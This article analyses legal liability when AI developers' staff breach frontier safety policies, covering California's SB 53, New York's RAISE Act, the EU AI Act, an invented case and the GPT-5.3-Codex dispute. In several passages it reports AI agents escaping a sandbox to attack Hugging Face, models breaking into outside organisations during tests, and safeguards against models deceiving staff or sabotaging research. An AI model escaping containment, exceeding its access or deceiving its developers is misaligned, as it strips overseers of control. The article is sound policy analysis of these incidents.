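# When an AI developer answers for staff who break its safety policies, and how to verify that the policies are enforced

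## Safety policies, the people who break them, and how a firm can be made to answer

An AI developer's safety policy is a set of rules it writes for itself about how it will test, release, secure and monitor its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

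The employees who carry out these policies sometimes break them. A test runs late, someone switches off a filter and forgets to turn it back on, or a manager approves a release without proper review. Although the policies are new, whether the company must answer for a breach, in court or before a regulator, depends mostly on legal rules much older than the AI industry.

### What the policies contain

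Most of the policies start from a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make severe harm much more likely if a model had it. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, is met when a model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The policies most often address biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

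A threshold does nothing until someone tests the model against it. Developers therefore promise evaluations, typically before release, during training and again afterwards. Some also promise full elicitation, meaning that testers will work to draw out the best performance the model is capable of, because a dangerous model can look harmless if the tester asks badly. When a model crosses a threshold, further promises take effect. They concern safeguards on the released product (filters that block dangerous requests, say, or limits on who gets access) and the security of the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief could copy. METR counted how many of the twelve policies contained each element:

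| Element | What the developer undertakes | Policies, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To define the abilities that call for stronger protection | 9 |
| Weight security | To keep unauthorised people from getting the model's weights | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | To limit misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Halting deployment | To hold back a release if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
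| Halting development | To stop building the model if safeguards are not ready | 8 |
| Full elicitation | To test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | To test at stated points or intervals | 9 |
| Accountability | To set up internal or outside oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updating | To revise the policy by a stated process | 12 |

The low count for elicitation matters because an employee at one of the other five companies could perhaps run a weak test without violating the policy as written.

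Safety policies also specify who makes the final decisions. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, internal experts draft a periodic Risk Report on the company's models and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Under the policy, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, the board receives quarterly updates on those reports, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed the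 policy's main procedures.

METR's counts describe company policies as they stood in December 2025, and such policies change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and made some commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Anyone who alleges a breach must first find the version in force on the day it allegedly happened.

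### The published policy and the procedures behind it

Engineers seldom work from the document that outsiders read. In a published policy, a developer might promise to test a model for cyber risk before release. An internal procedure determines which tests the team runs, who records the results and in what system, and who must approve the move to the next stage. Some internal rules do become public. Anthropic gave staff its procedure for reporting breaches in February 2026 and posted it online in March, according to the company's web page of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The same page lists security controls that Anthropic planned in October 2024, including a rule that nobody gets access to model weights without a written justification and a colleague's approval. Anthropic labelled that list non-binding.

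A company's internal rules and its public promises can be broken separately. An engineer who opens the weights without the required second approval breaks an internal rule, but the public promise to keep the weights secure may still hold. A team can also follow its procedure exactly and still put the company in breach of its promise, if whoever wrote the procedure made it weaker than the promise.

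California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", but a company's best-known safety policy may not be that framework. Anthropic, for example, describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says it addresses SB 53's specific definitions in separate documents.

A policy's wording can also make a breach hard to establish. The passage of xAI's policy that METR quotes outlines procedures that the company "may utilize", and it is hard to see how an employee could breach wording that only permits a procedure. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and states that these are "not hard commitments". Even a firm duty can leave room for dispute. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post by an outside critic, alleges that the company missed a publication duty for its Claude Mythos model under version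 3.0 of its policy. The post argues in part that giving a small set of customers early access "might count" as public deployment, which would have triggered the duty at once. In the text now in force, the thirty-day limit for certain internally deployed models runs from when Anthropic itself determines that a model poses significantly greater risks.

### Four kinds of breach

Breaches can look alike from outside, because in each case a model is on the market without a check it should have had. How the check came to be missed matters a good deal in law, and there are four cases to distinguish.

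The first is an honest mistake. Anthropic disclosed a large one in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a software setting meant only for internal use had switched off filters on the platforms where outside contractors rate the model's answers. These filters block help with biological weapons, and they were off from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting also switched off logging, so nobody was alerted. Anthropic later used one of its models to check every message people had sent in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

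That result, though it is Anthropic's own finding, is reassuring about the harm but less so about the controls. The company concluded that other, similar problems it didn't know about had become more likely. The mistake also affected Anthropic's public Risk Report of February 2026, which did not include these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since changed its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

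A company can still be liable for an honest mistake, because carelessness can be enough for some kinds of liability. In July 2026 Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, reports that the incidents happened in third parties' test environments and describes new controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weakened safeguards. Members of Congress nevertheless asked about "any potential negligence" by the company in a letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The letter does not establish that Anthropic was negligent, but negligence is the right thing to ask about after a mistake.

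By contrast, someone who takes a shortcut knows the rule and breaks it to meet a deadline. This person usually wants the company to succeed, and the company may well profit from the breach. Shortcuts are also the breaches most likely to leave a false record, because the next stage of the process often cannot start until someone has marked the skipped step as done.

Some violations are deliberate acts against the firm. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a handful of people employed through its data-labeling vendors had exploited a weakness to get an API key (a credential that lets software call a model directly). They used the key to run models that their jobs did not require, including Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which they could use without its biological filters for about two weeks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90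 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took model weights or accessed customer data. Developers plan for people like this, but within limits. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its policy so that the security standard then in force did not cover sophisticated insiders.

The last kind is a breach that managers ordered or tolerated. An order is easy to recognise if someone wrote it down. Toleration is harder to recognise, as when a manager hears that a test is unfinished, says nothing, and lets the launch go ahead. The people who enforce the policy can also be involved in such a breach. Anthropic's policy provides for this by requiring that any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to at least one member of the board.

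### Anthropic's account of its own lapses in 2024

The sorting is harder with real events than with definitions. In October 2024, when it replaced the first version of its policy, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the old text and published four instances in which it "fell short of meeting the full letter" of the requirements. The account is history now, and the provisions it concerns have gone, but few developers have described procedural lapses of their own in such detail. Anthropic listed the following:

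- The company completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval had run out. It explained that the extra time had let its teams improve their elicitation.
- It replaced the test tasks that the policy specified for autonomy (a model's ability to work on its own) without first amending the policy. It regarded the new tasks as a stronger test and the old text as ambiguous on whether an amendment was necessary.
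- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering, or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain the company had not designed its evaluations to establish the "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin that the policy required to allow for growth in a model's abilities. Anthropic said that its techniques could not yet give confident predictions of that sort and that it had relied on rough ones.

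Anthropic found that all four posed minimal risk. That is plausible for a three-day delay. An outsider would find it harder to accept on trust for the third item, because weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. However, the company had disclosed the gap in an internal report and judged a serious underestimate unlikely.

The account does not name any employee or indicate whether anyone objected at the time, so a reader cannot tell mistakes from shortcuts or from decisions that managers approved. For three of the four lapses, Anthropic changed the policy's text: it doubled the testing interval to six months, resolved the ambiguity about test tasks, and added a note on the buffer. These changes may have been sensible repairs to flawed rules (the company argued that a short interval produced rushed and worse tests), or they may have been a way to make the rules fit what the company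 had already done. The published facts fit either reading. Anthropic also concluded that it needed a better process for tracking its own compliance, which is an admission that it had not been monitoring it closely enough.

### Three kinds of liability, and the questions to ask

Civil liability means that a court can order the firm to compensate someone it has wronged. Regulatory liability means that a public authority can enforce a rule against the firm through fines or orders. In California, for example, large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). American statutes often call a regulator's fine a "civil penalty", which can be confused with civil liability. Criminal liability means that a prosecutor can have the firm convicted and sentenced for an offence, which usually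 requires proof of a guilty state of mind. A single event can lead to all three kinds of liability.

A lawyer or regulator who has a broken safety policy on the desk would then ask, roughly in this order:

1. Does any law make the published policy binding, so that breaking it is itself unlawful?
2. Did the breach make a public statement misleading, or does it show negligence?
3. Does the employee's act count as the firm's? (Employers generally answer for wrongs that staff commit within the scope of their work, a rule known as respondeat superior.)
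4. Does the firm escape liability if it took reasonable steps to prevent the breach?
5. If it does not escape, how far does a good compliance programme reduce the penalty?
6. What evidence proves that the firm enforced its policy?
7. How can a regulator test that evidence?
8. Who should do the checking, and what keeps them independent?

### An invented case

The answers are easier to follow on one set of facts. The case below is invented.

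A developer has 3,000 employees and $2 billion in yearly revenue. It promises not to release a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, until it completes the model's cyber evaluation, which tests how much the model could help someone attack computer systems. A team lead facing a launch date records an unfinished evaluation as complete. The company includes that record in its public transparency report and in a submission to a federal customer. The model later causes $20 million in losses.

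The case has three versions:

- In version A, the team lead acted alone and hid it.
- In version B, the vice-president in charge of the business unit knew.
- In version C, the firm's own audit found the false record within weeks, and the firm reported it at once.

California's stricter duties begin at $500 million in revenue, as Kodama and Chen explain, and the developer's revenue is well above that. Its promise is firmer than many real ones because it has no hedges such as "may" or "aim to" that a defence lawyer could use. In version A, the lead took a shortcut that led to a lie, while in version B a manager tolerated the breach. Nobody in any version meant to hurt the firm.

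In this hypothetical case, nobody knows what the evaluation would have found if the team had finished it. It might have exposed the weakness behind the losses, or the model might have passed and been released on the same date.

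## Check whether a law makes the published policy binding

Publishing a safety policy does not ordinarily make it legally binding. The company can change the policy or fail to follow it, although laws on deception and carelessness still apply. Statutes in California and New York, however, require the largest developers to follow the policies they publish. European Union law imposes duties on developers regardless of what their policies contain.

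### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only large frontier developers need a frontier AI framework. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

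A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework. It has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets and tests capability thresholds, what protections follow from the results, how it secures model weights, and what internal governance ensures that all this is done. The framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. The Act doesn't specify any test the developer must run or any level of risk at which it must hold back a release, so the state enforces the commitments the developer chose to make.

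The framework is meant to manage "catastrophic risk", defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

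A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the other steps it took under the framework. The developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, with an exception for statements that it made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception does not cover a company that sincerely believed its statement but had no reasonable basis for it.

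A large developer that breaches any of these duties can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to smaller frontier developers too, but the penalty clause does not. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Customers who lost money because a developer ignored its framework must sue under other laws, which the Act leaves in place.

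Nobody routinely checks whether developers comply with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made this complaint in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) and predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers (whom the Act protects) and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

The rule on revisions can also make a breach harder to see. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It could change a rule on Monday, release a model under the new rule on Tuesday, and leave the old text on its website for weeks. It is open to argument whether a company can comply with a version that nobody outside has seen, since the Act requires it to publish the framework it follows. Either way, an investigator should ask for the internal record of when the company adopted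 each change, as well as checking the dates on the website.

### Whether one employee's lapse means that the firm failed to comply

A developer that follows its framework in nine releases probably still violates the Act if one employee skips a required step in the tenth. The clause that penalises a developer for failing to comply with its own framework does not mention intention, knowledge or carelessness, and it provides no defence for a company that took reasonable care. The Act's good-faith exception covers only statements, and lawmakers probably left it out of this clause deliberately. The Act also directs courts to interpret it liberally. Because the penalty depends on severity, a judge can set a small penalty for a trivial lapse instead of having to find that there was no violation.

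A defence lawyer would answer that the Act's duty falls on the company and concerns "technical and organizational protocols". In a company of several thousand people, somebody will miss a step every year. If the company's framework provides for audits and corrections, and an audit finds the missed step, then the protocols arguably worked. On the strict reading, every large developer would be in breach most of the time, which the legislature probably did not want.

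The strict reading fits the text better, but no court is known to have chosen between them. Often the framework's wording will settle the matter first. A company that writes "we will not release a model until its cyber evaluation is complete" has promised a result, and a single release without a complete evaluation breaks that promise, whoever was at fault. If the company instead writes "we maintain a process for evaluating cyber risk before release", it has promised a system, and a lapse may not break that promise as long as the process is real and people normally follow it.

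### The invented case under SB 53

The hypothetical developer promised a result, then released the model with the evaluation unfinished. Because the release was the company's own act, the Attorney General would not need to show what the team lead or anyone else knew. On the strict reading, the company failed to comply in all three versions of the example. The differences between them would affect the severity of the violation, and therefore the size of the penalty.

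This claim does not depend on the size of the losses, because the penalty clause does not require that any harm occurred. The losses came to $20 million, far below the Act's $1 billion line, but that line helps define the risks that a framework must address.

The company could argue that the promise was a voluntary addition to its framework, outside the Act's scope. Its cyber evaluation measures how much the model could help a person attack computer systems, whereas the Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The Attorney General would reply that the penalty applies to violations of the developer's "own" framework, with no division into binding and voluntary parts, and that a model good at helping attackers may also be good at attacking by itself. The Attorney General's argument is probably better, but it works only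 if the promise was in the framework, and a company can put its more ambitious promises in a separate document.

The false record produced false statements as well. The transparency report told readers that the evaluation was complete, which is a statement about compliance with the framework, and here the three versions come apart:

- In version A, the people who wrote the report believed it. Whether their belief was reasonable depends on what they did to check. A release team that accepted the word of someone under deadline pressure, without opening the test logs, would have a weak claim. If the law treats the lead's knowledge as the company's, there may be no good faith either.
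- In version B, a senior manager knew that the record was false, so the company would struggle to claim good faith at all.
- In version C, the company can probably rely on the exception for the time before its audit. It could not do so for long afterwards if it left the report uncorrected.

The submission to the federal customer may be a further violation, since the ban is not limited to public statements. The Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, but a contract is very unlikely to require a false test result.

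The Act does not define a violation, so the maximum penalty is uncertain. A cautious count gives three violations, for the release, the transparency report and the submission, and a maximum of $3 million. The Attorney General might add a fourth on the ground that a report with a false summary is not the "compliant document" the Act requires, but the company would call that double counting. Even $4 million is only 0.2% of the developer's yearly revenue.

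Counting violations by the day or by the reader would produce far larger penalties. California courts have sometimes allowed high counts under other statutes. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The consumer laws in that case allow $2,500 per violation, and violations were counted by individual marketing communication. With penalties of up to $1 million per violation, the same method would soon run into constitutional limits on excessive fines, so a court would more likely count by decision and document.

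### New York and the European Union

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely resembles SB 53. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the original in December 2025 and an agreed amendment in March 2026. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment brought the law closer to California's and defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

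The main duty in New York's Act uses the same verbs as California's, and the good-faith exception again covers only statements. Where the two laws differ, New York's is mostly better for holding a company to something definite. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which leaves less room for generalities. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act, which could eventually clarify some of its vague parts. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. It isn't clear whether "subsequent" means any later violation or only one that follows an earlier finding against the company. The Act expressly rules out private lawsuits based on it. Illinois has also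 passed a law, which adds mandatory audits.

The EU's AI Act defines a company's duties independently of the company's own policy, so they apply even if it has published none. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The law presumes systemic risk when training the model took more than 10^25 operations.

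A provider can show that it meets its duties under Article 55 of the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Companies that sign the code's Safety and Security chapter commit to write, implement and update a safety framework and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The chapter lists cyber offence among the risks they must always assess, so the invented developer's argument about scope would be unlikely to persuade the Commission. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies. A signatory that breaks its own framework does not automatically infringe the Act, but it loses its simplest way of showing that it met Article 55.

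Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, but only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The EU therefore requires fault, which the American statutes don't mention, but allows much larger fines. In version A, the Commission would probably look for negligence in how the company let a release depend on one person's record.

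| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Measure of the duty | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | Article 55, with the Code as one way to comply |
| Fault needed for a breach | None mentioned | None mentioned | Intention or negligence |
| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
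| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Ceiling for the invented developer | $3 million for three violations | $7 million for three violations | $60 million |

The New York figure assumes a release after the Act takes effect and counts the second and third violations as "subsequent".

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect, and it depended on how to read one table. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied it, treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, a first for an OpenAI launch. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

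OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), attaches requirements to the label. For models with High cybersecurity capability, it requires, among other safeguards, ones "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These protect against the model itself working against its developer, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. They are separate from the filters that stop outsiders from misusing the product.

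A few days after the launch, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not putting these safeguards in place. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and the company's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law, arguing that the framework requires the misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in proxy tests, and OpenAI's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

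The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column on risks, where OpenAI described two dangers of a High-cyber model. Attackers could do more damage with it, and, in conjunction with long-range autonomy, a model able to get round OpenAI's technical controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk. The safeguards column does not repeat the condition about long-range autonomy.

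The text gives OpenAI's reading some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a particular risk, and the only listed risk that misalignment safeguards could address is the one involving autonomy. For High biological capability, the table describes no such risk and calls for no misalignment safeguards. A second table, in its entry for long-range autonomy, also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High in any main category.

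The critics have the simpler reading. The safeguards column includes other conditions, such as "for external deployment", so the drafters could have stated this one there but did not. And if autonomy was always necessary, the separate item under cybersecurity would be nearly redundant, because the entry in the second table already covered the combination. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Before the dispute began, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had summarised the rule much as the Midas Project later read it, though it qualified the summary with "probably".

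OpenAI had already conceded in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous", explained what it had meant, and promised to be more explicit in future versions. The Midas Project replied that a company that finds its rules unclear should clarify them before it releases the model.

OpenAI also wrote in the system card that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that such monitoring would not be adequate for the report on safeguards that its framework describes. If the critics are right that the framework required the safeguards, this is strong evidence that OpenAI lacked at least one of them.

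If OpenAI was right about the text, the remaining question is whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this ability. Its own cyber exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, because an earlier and weaker model already led public rankings for autonomous work. The framework has no rule for who must prove the ability present or absent when there is no good test.

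OpenAI could defend itself against a charge of making a false statement by showing that it read its framework reasonably and in good faith, even if that reading was wrong. The arguments from the table might well be enough. Against a charge of failing to comply, the text of the Act does not excuse a reasonable mistake, so the judge would have to decide what the framework means. SB 53 contains no rule for doing so. In contract law, courts often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it, and a prosecutor would surely ask the court to do the same here. OpenAI could answer that a framework is not a contract and that nobody should be penalized under a rule whose meaning is in real doubt, but that answer is weaker than usual when the defendant wrote the rule.

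The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No known public ruling on the framework's meaning has followed. In October the office subpoenaed OpenAI over later security incidents. The California Department of Justice's press release, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), mentions general monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law but not the Codex dispute.

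The safeguard became an issue again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that experts again questioned whether OpenAI had implemented it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the attack. For example, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer can still fail to comply with its framework when there is no reportable incident, but *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes the state's November suit as making claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. *OpenAI may have violated California's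 AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project had made a second allegation under SB 53 in September, claiming that OpenAI had not published risk assessments for its Astra models that it had committed to publish, including on loss of control.

### Whether companies weaken their policies once the law binds them

If a company is liable only for what it promises, it can lower its liability by promising less, and over time every framework could become accurate but contain almost no commitments. The invented developer exposed itself to a penalty by stating flatly that it would finish the cyber evaluation before release. A competitor whose framework said it "may conduct evaluations where appropriate" could have released the same model in the same state and still complied. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the Act as requiring little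 more than that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and not break it.

The strength of this incentive depends on the consequences of a breach. A fine of a few million dollars would by itself hardly justify rewriting a policy at a company with billions in revenue. But a finding that the company broke its own safety rules could also be used in a private lawsuit or affect a government customer's decision, and in-house lawyers tend to advise against avoidable promises even when the fine is small. SB 53 and the EU Code partly counter this incentive. SB 53 requires a company that weakens its framework to publish a justification, and a signatory to the Code needs a framework that the AI Office will accept.

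Anthropic weakened the commitment to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, but its stated reasons were unrelated to the law. It argued that capability thresholds had proved hard to apply because tests often could neither show that a model was dangerous nor rule it out. It added that governments had acted slowly and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest protections. The policy also argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development.

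Two facts support the company's account of its motives, though any such account deserves some suspicion. Anthropic had already loosened parts of the policy in October 2024 and May 2025, before the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The company also deals with SB 53 in separate documents, so the Attorney General could probably never have enforced the promise to pause as part of a framework. Fear of the penalty is therefore a poor explanation for the rewrite.

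The use of separate documents is more troubling for supporters of the law than the rewrite. A company can keep its best-known promises in a voluntary policy, which it can revise freely, and put a narrower set in the framework that binds it. There may be good reasons for this, such as the need to match statutory definitions, but a reader who knows the voluntary policy may overestimate what the state can enforce. SB 53 still applies to the voluntary policy in part, because its ban on misleading statements also covers a developer's claims about how it manages catastrophic risk in general.

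OpenAI's conduct in the Codex dispute fits the objection somewhat better. Soon after its wording became legally binding, the company announced that it would redraft it so that the misalignment safeguards apply in fewer cases than many readers had thought. OpenAI maintains that it always meant this, and one episode doesn't establish a trend. The new wording would also be clearer, so the episode suggests that legal force may make policies both narrower and more exact, which would reduce safety but make breaches easier to prove.

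The usual reply to this objection is that the state should set minimum standards. If the law required every large developer to finish a cyber evaluation before release, no developer could escape the duty by leaving it out of its framework. Article 55 already does roughly this in the EU. Some developers now say they want more such rules. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that such rules might be necessary but might also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply. The $500 million threshold would address much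 of that concern as long as it also applied to the new duties.

Minimum standards would remove the incentive to keep quiet only about what the law requires. A company deciding whether to promise a second round of testing, beyond the required one, would still have that incentive. The minimum is also hard to write. A statute that names particular tests will be out of date within a year or two. Requiring "state of the art" evaluation, as Article 55 does, lets the law keep up with the field, but the company and the regulator then have to argue about what the state of the art was on the day of the release.

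## Check whether the breach made a public statement misleading or shows negligence

A developer can be liable under much older laws even if SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover it, or if the promise it broke was in a voluntary policy that those acts do not enforce. Consumer-protection law forbids misleading the public, securities law forbids misleading investors, and negligence law makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause. Under all three, the breach of a safety policy is only evidence of a wrong, so whoever sues must prove more than the breach.

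### What makes a statement deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC need not show that the company intended to mislead, so a developer can violate section 5 with a statement that its communications team believed.

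California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. To show that a practice was "fraudulent", the Attorney General has to show only that it was likely to deceive the public, which is a weaker standard than fraud has elsewhere in law. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks another law. Many California courts consider a practice "unfair" if its harm outweighs its usefulness.

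The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order, which commonly lasts twenty years, and then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each breach of the order. California can seek up to $2,500 per violation from the start. In a complaint against Hyundai, the California Attorney General described such penalties as mandatory for each act of unfair competition. Customers cannot sue under section 5. They can sue under the California law if they lost money or property, but a court can only order the company to return what it took from them, not to pay damages for other losses.

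An FTC case from 2002 shows how deception law deals with an employee's mistake. The drug company Eli Lilly ran an email reminder service for people taking medicines such as the antidepressant Prozac, and it promised them confidentiality. In June 2001 an employee announced the end of the service in an email that showed every recipient all 669 subscribers' addresses. The FTC alleged that Lilly lacked the measures its promise implied, because it had not properly trained or supervised the employee and had no adequate check on the message before it went out. The FTC did not argue that the leak alone made the promise false. Lilly settled and agreed to set up a security programme, so no court tested the theory. If the theory is right, a developer that publishes a safety policy also implies that it takes reasonable steps to make its staff follow it.

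A safety policy may count as advertising under California law even if the developer argues that it wrote the policy for governments and researchers. Nike made a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike*, after a campaigner sued over press releases and letters in which the company had defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that a company's factual statements about its own operations can count as commercial speech when it makes them to promote sales, and that the state's false advertising laws then apply. That decision would easily cover a safety policy that a sales team sends to banks and hospitals, but it would be much harder to apply to a submission to a legislature.

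### Factual claims and aspirations

Whether a breach makes a statement misleading depends heavily on the wording. These are invented examples of the kinds of sentence that appear in safety policies and the publicity around them:

| Wording | What would make it misleading |
|---|---|
| "We complete a cyber evaluation before every release" | A single release without one |
| "We will complete a cyber evaluation before every release" | Having no intention of doing so, or leaving the promise online while breaking it |
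| "We have a process for evaluating cyber risk" | Having no real process, or one that staff commonly ignore |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | Not believing it, or lacking the basis that a reader would expect |
| "Safety is at the heart of what we do" | Almost nothing |

Courts call the last kind of sentence puffery and assume that no reasonable person relies on it. The entry on belief follows *Omnicare*, a 2015 securities case in which the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. A company that called its safeguards adequate without having tested them could be liable on that ground.

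Hedges such as "we aim to" protect a developer that tried to run the test and failed. They protect a developer much less if its managers had already decided to skip the test, because the company was then claiming an aim it did not have.

Like SB 53, this gives companies a reason to keep their safety claims vague, but the incentive is weaker here because companies make those claims partly to satisfy buyers. A hospital that asks whether a model has passed its cyber evaluation will probably not sign a contract if the developer says only that it cares about safety.

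### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The case tests whether deception law applies to a developer that allegedly broke its internal safety rules.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI grew out of the July attack on Hugging Face. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to OpenAI's account in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

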